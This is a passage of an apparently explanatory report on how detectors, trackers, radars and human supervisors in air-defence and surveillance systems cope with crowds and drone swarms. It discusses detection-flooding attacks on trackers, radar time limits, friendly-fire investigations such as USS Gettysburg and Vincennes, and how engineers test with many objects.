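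When a crowd appears without an attacker, suppression is unlikely to be the main cause of delay on a graphics processor. The tracker is more likely to run out of time first. Chen and colleagues' attack usually produced more than 20,000 boxes per image, five times as many as the 200 people in the earlier example would produce. Detectors without suppression, such as YOLO26, remove one source of delay but don't reduce the tracker's workload.

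### What an admission cap costs

Engineers can limit a stage's running time with an admission cap, which fixes the maximum number of detections that may enter it. *TrackFlood* tested caps placed between the RT-DETR detector and the ByteTrack tracker, using the standard perturbation size. RT-DETR detected an average of 22.8 objects per unaltered image. The table shows what share of those detections each cap let through, and how much slower than normal the system ran on the altered images.

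| Cap per image | Normal detections let through | Slowdown on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.08× |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01× |

A cap of 10 nearly restored normal speed but discarded 58% of the detections the system would ordinarily use. This was a poor trade, since the uncapped system was only 8% slower than normal and met every deadline. Caps would be more useful under the heavier loads that caused missed deadlines, but *TrackFlood* reports cap results only for the standard perturbation. It also counts the detections that passed the cap but doesn't check whether they were correct or how well the tracker then performed.

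In a real crowd of 200, a cap of 10 detections would include at most 5% of people. The cap keeps the detections with the highest confidence, so people who are partly hidden or far away would tend to be dropped first. *TrackFlood* also tested a limit of three detections in each region of the image. This limit kept only a third of RT-DETR's normal detections and would affect tight groups most.

A cap on detections reduces work only for the stages that come after it. The widely used Ultralytics version of YOLO keeps at most 300 detections by default. It applies this limit after suppression, so the limit reduces the tracker's work but not suppression's. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, the number of boxes leaving suppression under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. Gu and colleagues point out that this does not show that suppression ran any faster.

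Better evidence supports caps inside the tracker, although it comes from a group that overlaps with the *TrackFlood* team. TrackShield, a system described by Gu and colleagues, limits how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching. Under the SlowTrack attack, these limits alone cut tracking time from 140 to 13 ms, and also deleting suspected false tracks cut it to 6 ms. However, TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy, measured by its MOTA score, which the attack had reduced from 57% to 1%.

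TrackShield uses limits that 99% of ordinary test images stayed below. A real crowd much denser than the scenes in those images would also exceed the limits, and the tracker would then ignore real people to stay on time.

### How many objects a radar can follow

A fixed camera records everything in its view at once. Many modern radars instead steer a narrow beam electronically and look in one direction at a time. Each look lasts for a period called the dwell time, and the radar must return to each object regularly to keep its track accurate. The share of radar time that one track uses is its dwell time divided by the interval between updates, as *Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) defines it. If every track needs the same dwell and interval, the radar can follow them all only if:

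number of tracks × dwell time ÷ update interval ≤ 1

Suppose a radar takes 10 ms to update a track and must update each track once a second. Each track then uses 1% of the radar's time, so five tracks would use 5%, 100 would use all of it, and 200 would need twice the time available. The radar must also search for new objects, and if searching takes half its time, the limit is 50 tracks.

The limit also depends on distance. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (Lu, Gursoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the strength of an echo relative to noise is proportional to the dwell time and falls with the fourth power of distance. An object twice as far away needs a dwell 16 times as long for the same accuracy. In the example, the dwell would rise from 10 to 160 ms, and the limit would fall from 50 tracks to 3. A claim about how many objects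 a radar can follow is therefore incomplete without the distance and accuracy.

A radar that has to follow 200 objects in half its time can give each one only a quarter of the planned time. It could shorten each dwell to 2.5 ms, which doubles the typical measurement error in Lu and colleagues' model, or update each track every four seconds instead of every second. The uncertainty in position caused by unpredictable acceleration grows with the square of the time between updates. If objects typically accelerate by 5 metres per second squared in directions the tracker cannot predict, this uncertainty is 2.5 metres after one second and 40 metres after four. If drones were flying 10 metres apart, the tracker could then no longer tell them apart by position. The resulting identity switches could make a shortage of radar time look like a fault in the tracker.

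The radar can also make time for tracking by searching less. Suppose it spends half its time searching and scans its whole area every 5 seconds. If tracking takes up 90% of its time, a full scan takes 25 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres per second could then travel 1,250 metres between scans, instead of 250. The radar would still have good tracks for the objects already on the screen, so the operator might not notice that new ones were appearing later and closer.

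Confirming new objects also takes radar time. Radars commonly require several detections before they open a track, so that noise does not create false ones. If a radar uses four extra looks of 10 ms each to confirm each new object, confirming 200 objects takes 8 seconds of radar time. The radar can easily fit this in if the objects arrive over an hour, but not if they arrive within a few seconds.

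The formula is a simplification, and real radars can sometimes exceed its limit. One dwell can measure several objects if they lie in the same beam at different distances. A radar can also work on other tasks while it waits for an echo, which arrives 0.1 ms after the pulse is sent if the object is 15 km away. *Dynamic Adaptive Resource Scheduling for Phased Array Radar* (2024) describes how to fit tasks into these gaps, provided that no two need to transmit or receive at the same moment.

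Other sensors that examine one object at a time have the same limit. Some drone defences use a zoom camera to confirm what a radar or microphone has detected. If the camera needs 3 seconds for each drone, checking 5 drones takes 15 seconds and checking 200 takes 10 minutes.

### Which tracks a full radar neglects

Multifunction radars usually operate at the limit of their time or energy, according to *A Constrained POMDP Formulation and Algorithmic Solution for Radar Resource Management* (Schöpe, Driessen and Yarovoy, 2021). Giving one task more time then leaves less for the others, and a program called a scheduler determines which tasks get less.

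*Quality of Service Based Radar Resource Management for Navigation and Positioning* (Müller, Durst and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical rule for choosing a radar's next task. Each task has a due time and a priority. If any tasks are overdue, the radar performs the one with the highest priority. Otherwise, it performs the task due next. This works well while the radar can keep up. In a lasting overload, some task is always overdue, so the radar may never perform the lowest-priority tasks.

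Suppose the radar in the example has time for 50 tracks but must follow 80, ranked by priority. Under a strict priority rule, it updates the top 50 every second and drops the other 30. If it shared its time equally, it would update all 80 every 1.6 seconds. The uncertainty from unpredictable acceleration would rise from 2.5 to 6.4 metres for every object, but the radar would not lose any of them for lack of time.

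Newer schedulers are designed to strike a better compromise than either of these. Schöpe and colleagues divide the radar's time to minimise a chosen overall measure, such as the combined uncertainty of all the tracks. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to divide time between tracking and searching, with a penalty for objects the radar has not yet found. Both groups tested their methods in simulation. The results depend on how designers weigh the goals, and Schöpe and colleagues doubt that any single measure would suit every user.

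Priorities also depend on identification, so a decoy that the system cannot distinguish from an armed drone gets the same share of radar time. A track's priority can become outdated if the radar does not update it often enough. If an object was flying away when the radar last measured it and has since turned towards the defended site, the scheduler will keep its priority low until the radar measures it again.

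### How tracking errors waste responses

Once the system has a list of tracks, it or its operator must decide which response to use against each one. Military planners call this the weapon–target assignment problem. In its simplest form, each object has a value that reflects how much harm it could do, and each response has a probability of stopping it. The aim is to minimise the total expected harm:

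expected harm = sum over all objects of value × (1 − p)^k

When responses succeed or fail independently, each additional response to the same object helps less than the one before. If each response has a 70% chance of stopping the object, the first reduces the object's chance of getting through from 100% to 30%, and the second from 30% to 9%. It is therefore usually better to respond to every object once before responding to any twice, unless some are much more dangerous than others.

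Real problems are harder because each response may have a different chance of success against each object. If ten different interceptors can each go to any of ten drones, there are ten billion possible plans. Software can find a good plan without checking them all, but it can only plan for the tracks it has.

Suppose ten equally dangerous drones approach and the defence has ten interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. With a perfect list of tracks, the defence sends one interceptor to each drone, and on average three drones get through. The table shows how errors in the list change that average if the system uses all ten interceptors at once.

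| Error in the list of tracks | What happens | Drones that get through on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | All ten drones get one interceptor | 3.0 |
| Two drones have no track | Two other drones get a second interceptor | 4.0 |
| Two drones have duplicate tracks | Those two get a second interceptor, and two others get none | 4.0 |
| Two tracks are birds | Two interceptors go to birds, and two drones get none | 4.4 |

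Duplicate and missing tracks do the same damage here, because either one leaves two drones with no interceptor while two others get a second. False tracks are worse, because an interceptor sent to a bird cannot stop any drone. Duplicate tracks can come from overlapping boxes that survive suppression or from two sensors that report the same drone at slightly different positions.

After each attempt to stop an object, the system has to judge whether it succeeded before choosing the next response. If an identity switch swaps the tracks of two drones at that moment, the system may record the surviving drone as destroyed and send a second interceptor after the wreckage of the other.

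Duplicate reports can also use up the people available to respond. If a station has four patrols and the software reports one abandoned suitcase, filmed by three cameras, as three suitcases, three patrols may go to the same place.

A defence can run out of responses because it has used up its stock, such as interceptors, or because it cannot respond fast enough. A launcher that needs 10 seconds for each object can deal with 360 in an hour but only 6 in a minute. With enough interceptors, it could handle an attack by 50 drones spread over an hour. If all 50 were within reach only during the same minute, 44 would get through without a response, however many interceptors remained.

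### Why "overwhelmed" rarely says what ran out

Journalists and officials often say that a large attack "overwhelmed" or "saturated" a defence. Outsiders usually know only roughly how many objects arrived and how many got through, and many different failures can produce the same totals. An investigator would need the system's records to tell which failure occurred.

| What ran out | What the records would show |
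|---|---|
| Computing time | Results that came after their deadline, or skipped images |
| Room for tracks | A number of tracks that stopped rising while detections continued to rise |
| Radar time | Longer gaps between updates, or new objects first detected at closer range |
| Responses | Objects that the system tracked and identified but nobody engaged |
| Nothing | The same share of objects lost as in smaller attacks |

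The last row is easy to overlook, because more drones get through in a larger attack even when the defence has capacity to spare.

Neither side has much reason to publish records showing which capacity ran out. A defender who did so would show attackers where the system is weak. Attackers don't normally have the defender's records, and they benefit from claiming that the attack exceeded the defence's limits.

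Such a figure can mean little, as a Russian claim shows. On 22 July 2026, the Russian state news agency TASS cited an article in *Military Thought*, a magazine of the Russian Defence Ministry. The article said that in February 2026 a swarm of 20 to 30 drones "overloaded Ukrainian air defenses by 300-400%". TASS's opening sentence gave only the higher figure. Its report did not name a place or an air-defence system, or explain what the percentage measured or how it was calculated. The figure is unverified, and the ministry has an interest in presenting its drones as effective.

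If the percentage compares the number of drones with the number the defence could handle at once, then 20 to 30 drones were three to five times its capacity, depending on how one reads "overloaded by". A capacity of 4 to 10 drones could be that of a single gun or launcher, but hardly that of a whole country's air defences, since Russia sends hundreds of drones in one attack. The article also describes the drones as autonomous groups that divided roles among themselves, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that Russian drones reorganise in flight.

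## What incidents show about human supervision under load

Many of these systems rely on a person to catch the software's errors before anyone acts on them. How well that works in a crowded scene depends on how many objects the person can follow, how closely they check software that is usually right, and whether they have any other source of information.

### How many moving objects a person can follow

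In the standard laboratory test, ten identical crosses appear on a screen and a few of them flash. All ten then move unpredictably, and the viewer has to remember which ones flashed. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets*, found that people could follow five of the ten with more than 85% accuracy.

The number of moving objects a person can track depends on the objects' speed and spacing. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) found in *How Many Objects Can You Track?* that people could follow up to eight slow objects but only one very fast one. They linked the limit to how finely people can direct their attention, so objects that pass close together are harder to follow, as they are for software.

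Remembering which object is which is harder than keeping track of a group of objects. In *Tracking Unique Objects* (2007), Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues asked people to follow cartoon animals. People could keep track of about 2.3 to 3.4 animals when they only had to point out all the ones they had been following, but only 1.4 to 2.6 when they had to find a particular one, such as the zebra.

An operator at a console can supervise far more objects than they could follow by eye, because the system marks each one with a number and a label. The operator therefore depends on the labels. If an identity switch moves a label to the wrong object and nothing else on the screen contradicts it, the operator will notice only if they were watching both objects at the time.

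Like a zoom camera, a supervisor who checks objects one at a time can fall behind when many arrive at once, unless each check becomes shorter.

### Why people miss the errors of reliable software

People watch software less closely when it rarely fails and they have other work to do. In a flight simulation reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to step in when the software missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it varied during the session. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults. Volunteers could therefore recognise the faults, but often did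 not notice them while busy with other tasks.

People may also follow wrong advice when they have better evidence in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the gauges contradicted them and the researchers had said that the gauges were always right.

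Two experiments tested how computer advice affects decisions under time pressure. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Accurate advice from a computer helped, but pilots who received inaccurate advice did worse than pilots with no computer. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the computer told pilots what to do than when it only described the ice. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 volunteers pair targets with weapons. With software that was right 80% of the time, errors did more harm when it recommended a pairing than when it only organised the information.

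These simulations had few objects and no real danger, so their percentages do not carry over to a warship or a control room, but they suggest that supervisors perform worse as workload rises. This matters because the number of errors left after supervision is the number of objects × the software's error rate × the share of errors the supervisor misses. The table assumes that the software mislabels 1% of objects, and it uses invented catch rates for the supervisor that fall as the number of objects rises.

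| Objects | Software errors on average | Share the supervisor catches | Errors left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |

In this example, 40 times as many objects lead to 280 times as many uncaught errors, even though the software is as accurate as before. A test of the software alone would not show this increase.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

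On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025.

The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg uses Aegis, an automated system that combines sensor information and controls the ship's weapons. The ships had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

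The cruiser's crew had two systems for identifying friendly aircraft, and both had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically.

Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the evening. The carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets at about 5 p.m. Link 16 then failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's commanding officer, who called his superiors to voice concern. The defence lasted several hours, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*.

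As the jets returned, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew directs its weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF equipment was faulty. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets approaching the carrier appeared on their screens as "unknown". The crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile, although investigators found several pieces of information that should have identified the jets as friendly.

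Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the cruiser Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Others in the strike group already had correct information. At 11:25 the group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that the group had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Since Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

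A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile when the equipment is unreliable. Suppose nine in ten objects approaching a carrier are friendly, and hostile ones never reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1% of the time, an object that does not reply has about a 92% chance of being hostile. If faults block half of the friendly replies, the chance is only 18%. An operator who does not know about the fault would see the same missing reply and treat it as much stronger evidence than it is.

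The jets' movement probably did little to correct the mistake, because a landing aircraft descends towards the carrier and an anti-ship missile also heads for the ship.

### Technical, training and command causes

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many of the technical faults. The IFF equipment sometimes showed outdated replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or did not match replies with the radar picture shared between ships. The table separates these faults from the human causes.

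| Kind of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Technical | IFF and Link 16 failed repeatedly. Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. |
| Training | Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Members of the crew skipped steps that would have prevented the firing, and nobody challenged the decision forcefully enough. |
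| Command | Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and the air-defence plan did not reach every unit. Information about the equipment faults did not go up the chain of command properly, and the strike group did little to fix the IFF problems. |

Official accounts give these causes different weight. The short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, but no equipment fault. Yet Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct faults in Aegis. The equipment was therefore more than a minor factor, although the crew had enough other information to avoid firing.

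Investigators held the commanding officer responsible. They concluded that he had a poor picture of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a clear one, and that his decision was wrong given everything he could have known. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes the report's verdict as "neither reasonable nor prudent", while The War Zone quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The Navy relieved the officer of command in January 2025. The admiral who approved the investigation wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the strike group.

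Breaking Defense also reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This resembles the laboratory findings, but the students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment knew that their gauges were accurate and could have checked the aid against them. The new shift on Gettysburg did not know that one of its main means of checking had failed. A proper handover could have told them about the failure, which vigilance alone would not have revealed.

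The evidence that the number of objects contributed is indirect. The attack led commanders to reassign aircraft at short notice, and investigators listed distractions among the causes. Press accounts of the investigation do not give the number of tracks on the cruiser's screens or describe any saturation of its computers or radar. The radar found the jets and tracked them accurately enough for a missile to hit one, so the failure was in identification. Those accounts also leave unclear whether a person or the software first applied the label "cruise missile".

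### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

In findings published in 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence said the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the threats expected from Iraq. The Tornado met those criteria and did not reply to IFF queries, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but their training had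 focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the operators had mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days. The board recommended involving operators more. It also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed poorly and that the batteries had too little information about the wider air situation.

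Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with roughly 60 Patriot batteries, so the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three shootdowns on average. Few flights passed every battery, so the real error rate per encounter was probably higher. Even so, with this many encounters, a rare error can cause several accidents without any battery facing a crowded attack.

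John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, also blamed crew training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that routine drills do not prepare operators to supervise automation in unfamiliar situations. A crew that has only practised accepting correct classifications has no experience of rejecting a wrong one in under a minute.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Vincennes also used Aegis, but its crew acted on reports that contradicted correct information from the system. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake made by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

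The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But members of the crew reported a descending aircraft and a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator may have picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner moved away. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

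Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, gave it 4131. When the network merged the two tracks, it kept 4131. Dotterway (1992), in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, described how 4474 then passed to a distant, descending US Navy aircraft. Anyone on Vincennes who looked up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. The effect would have been the same as an identity switch, although the tracker had followed both aircraft correctly.

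Fogarty instead emphasised stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to what they already expected. After one early report of an F-14, an officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending while the system showed it climbing. Fogarty's explanation and the track-number explanation can both be partly true, since the crew would have accepted a wrong reading more easily if it matched what they expected.

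Better automatic identification alone would therefore not have prevented the error. The investigation led to a recommendation to show altitude more clearly on the ship's large displays, where the crew could have seen that the aircraft was climbing. General training to distrust automation would not have helped either, because this crew needed to rely on its system more. A supervisor needs to know which information is reliable at a given moment, and that differed between the two incidents.

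The fatal decision concerned a single aircraft in airspace that was not especially crowded. The crew's workload came mainly from having to deal with that aircraft during a gun battle.

### Kuwait, March 2026: a reported human error

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, early in the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It gave no cause for the friendly fire and announced an investigation.

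Later reports suggest that a pilot shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, though the phrase "air defenses" implies an automated ground battery struggling with too many targets. According to Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, people familiar with preliminary information said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Officials had not confirmed this account.

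No later official finding has replaced the March statement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October 2026, still cites only that statement for the three losses.

If the unofficial account is right, the case would show that people also misidentify aircraft in busy airspace, even without a ground system that classifies targets for them. It would not be evidence that automated ground defences failed under load. Faulty data could still have contributed, because a fighter pilot depends on radar, IFF and instructions from controllers. Investigators would need to establish what information the pilot received from them before dividing the blame between the pilot and the equipment.

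### Port Shuaiba, March 2026: nothing to supervise

On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The Army's investigation, which the Associated Press obtained on 2 December 2026, found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded (Associated Press, in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026).

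The soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m. after an alarm. At about 9.38 a.m. loudspeakers announced that it was safe to come out, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. A person who checks alerts can reject a false alarm but cannot correct a missed detection that produces no alert. The soldiers' only direct warning was a strange sound that some heard for about 10 seconds before the explosion, according to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News report carried by KJLH.

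The Army's published findings do not describe a radar or operator that had too many objects to handle when this drone went undetected. Investigators wrote that Iran had launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, in the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, but they were describing the whole campaign. The published findings do not connect those numbers with the failure to detect this drone.

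There is more direct evidence of a gap in coverage. One soldier told investigators he knew of no air defence at the port, and another had heard from the regional command that counter-drone equipment there was not a priority. Other soldiers told the Associated Press that the only air-defence support came from a Patriot system near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. An unnamed official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said the weapon was a jet-powered version of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone. A system without a suitable sensor in range could miss such a drone even if it were the only object in the sky.

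Overload can't be ruled out, because the report is heavily redacted, with more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages blank. If overload was the cause, records from the radar nearest the port should show that it was tracking many other objects or delaying its searches just before the strike. If the cause was a gap in coverage, they should show that the drone flew outside the radar's view or returned a signal too weak to detect.

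### Why accidents do not measure the machine's share of the error

None of these cases shows how well the machine alone detected, followed and identified objects. In the Gettysburg and Tornado cases, faulty equipment, missing communications and human decisions all contributed, and changing any one of them might have prevented each shootdown. To measure how much the machine contributed, an experimenter would have to show the same recorded scene to crews with and without the faulty classification, and vary the number of objects separately.

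The older cases are also weak evidence about learned detectors. Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in 1988 classified and displayed objects mainly by fixed rules. When investigators found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, engineers could look up those criteria and narrow them. A learned classifier's criteria are spread across a very large number of numerical parameters, so its errors may be harder to explain and correct. The findings about people probably apply better to learned systems, because an operator with one minute and no independent information faces much the same problem with either kind of software.

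Accidents also don't show what share of errors supervisors catch. Investigators examine cases where a supervisor accepted a wrong classification, while a correct rejection may leave only a log entry. Suppose one force's operators catch 95 of 100 software errors and another's catch 5 of 10. Each force has five accidents to investigate, although the first misses 5% of the errors and the second misses half. The police can come closer to a real rate because they also record false alarms that did not lead to a stop, such as four of the Met's ten false alarms in 2024–25.

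## How engineers test with crowds and swarms

Nobody chooses the conditions of an accident, and they usually occur only once. To learn how a system performs when many objects appear at once, engineers have to create the crowd themselves and control how it changes.

### Why single-object tests are not enough

Suppose a drone defence detects and follows a lone drone correctly in 490 of 500 test flights, a success rate of 98%. These flights don't test whether non-maximum suppression would delete a neighbouring drone's box or whether the tracker would confuse two tracks, and they leave the computer and radar with time to spare. Crowding failures need at least two objects, and some, such as a full track list, may need a hundred or more.

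The result is still useful as a baseline. If the number of drones didn't affect performance, the system would lose about 4 out of 200. If it loses 60 in a trial, crowding or a capacity limit probably accounts for most of the 56 additional losses.

Machines can also affect one another. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military AI from the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls the results emergent behaviour. For example, two turrets that each choose the nearest target may both fire at the same drone, which no test of a single turret would show. The guide recommends looking for such behaviour in both live and simulated tests.

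Engineers cannot try every combination of conditions. Suppose performance depends on six factors: number of objects, spacing, similarity, clutter, distance and light. With five settings for each, there are 5^6 = 15,625 cases. Running each case ten times would take 156,250 runs, or about 108 days of continuous computing at one minute per run. A test range that managed four live runs a day would need nearly 11 years to run each case once. A seventh factor with five settings would multiply these figures by five.

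### Ways to stage a crowd

The cheapest method is to replay recorded video or radar data through the software. The sensor noise and the people's behaviour are real, and engineers can run two versions of the software on the same crowd, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its footage from London and Cardiff. But engineers cannot change the crowd in a recording. They cannot use the MOT20 videos to isolate the effect of density, for instance, because the videos differ in other ways too. A recording also stays the same whatever the software does, so if new radar software would have pointed the beam somewhere else, the recording has no echoes from that direction.

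In a synthetic scene, engineers can put 5, 50 or 200 people in the same square under the same light. The graphics program records exactly where each person is, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. However, a learned detector may respond to flaws in the artificial images, such as edges that are too clean, and so do better or worse than it would on real ones. Synthetic scenes may be more reliable for showing which crowds are hard than for predicting exact scores. The MOTCOM score, for example, predicted tracking difficulty about equally well on real and computer-generated videos.

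A full simulation models the whole chain, so each stage affects the next. For example, the more time a radar spends tracking objects, the less it has to search for new ones. Engineers can run thousands of cases this way, but a simulation shows only the effects that somebody has built into it.

*Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Cheney and King, 2020), a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a simulation of unarmed drones searching an area that contained between 2 and 38 objects. Whenever an object came into view, the program used a random number and a table of probabilities to decide whether the sensor had classified it correctly. The probabilities depended on the drone's altitude but not on what else was nearby. This suited a study of search methods, but the simulation could not have shown a detector failing in a crowd, because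 the simulated sensor would have been just as accurate with 1,000 objects in view.

Simulations also give up detail for speed. When Cheney and King lengthened their simulation's time step from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, its output files shrank by 83% and the simulated mission time changed by only 2.3%. The larger step was accurate enough for slow search drones. But a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 15 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it could pass a neighbour without the simulation showing them side by side.

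In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the system's real computer runs its real software while another machine supplies simulated signals from 200 objects. This is a good way to find limits on computing time and memory, which depend on the processor. But the signals often enter behind the antenna or camera lens, so the test misses faults in those parts, such as two drones merging into one radar return, unless the engineers simulate them too.

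In live trials, real sensors observe surrogates, which are volunteers, cheap drones or target missiles that stand in for the real thing. Live trials can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as dust, radio interference or a confused operator. However, testers can rarely repeat large trials, because a trial with 200 drones needs 200 aircraft, closed airspace and a plan for collisions.

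Safety rules restrict live trials further. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently checks whether weapons work, says in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that target missiles may not fly close to crewed Navy ships or directly at them. The Navy therefore tests close-range defences on a remotely controlled former destroyer. That ship is nearing the end of its service life, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

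Testers also need an independent record of where every object was. DOT&E found that the quality of position data varied between American test ranges, and sometimes between aircraft in the same test. This is a particular problem for dense groups. If drones fly 10 metres apart and their logs are accurate only to 10 metres, testers cannot tell a correct track from an identity switch.

### A test plan for 5, 50 and 200 objects

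Suppose engineers want to know how a drone defence copes as the number of drones rises from 5 to 200. They first simulate 50 drones that are 40 metres apart and look different from one another, with no birds among them. They then change one factor at a time. The invented results in the table show the share of drones that the system tracks correctly from start to finish.

| Factor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
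|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drones | 5: 98% | 25: 98% | 50: 97% | 100: 96% | 200: 58% |
| Spacing | 80 m: 98% | 40 m: 97% | 20 m: 95% | 10 m: 71% | 5 m: 40% |
| Drones that look identical | None: 97% | 25%: 96% | 50%: 94% | 75%: 92% | All: 90% |
| Birds among the drones | 0: 97% | 25: 96% | 50: 95% | 100: 77% | 200: 46% |

The starting case appears in every row, so the plan has 17 different cases. Repeating each case 20 times takes 340 runs, compared with 12,500 for every combination of these settings.

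When the engineers add drones, they enlarge the formation to keep the spacing at 40 metres. Otherwise they would change number and density together. They also start every run with all the drones in view, so that the rate of arrival does not affect the result. A larger formation extends farther from the sensor, so they should check that the drones the system loses are not just the most distant ones.

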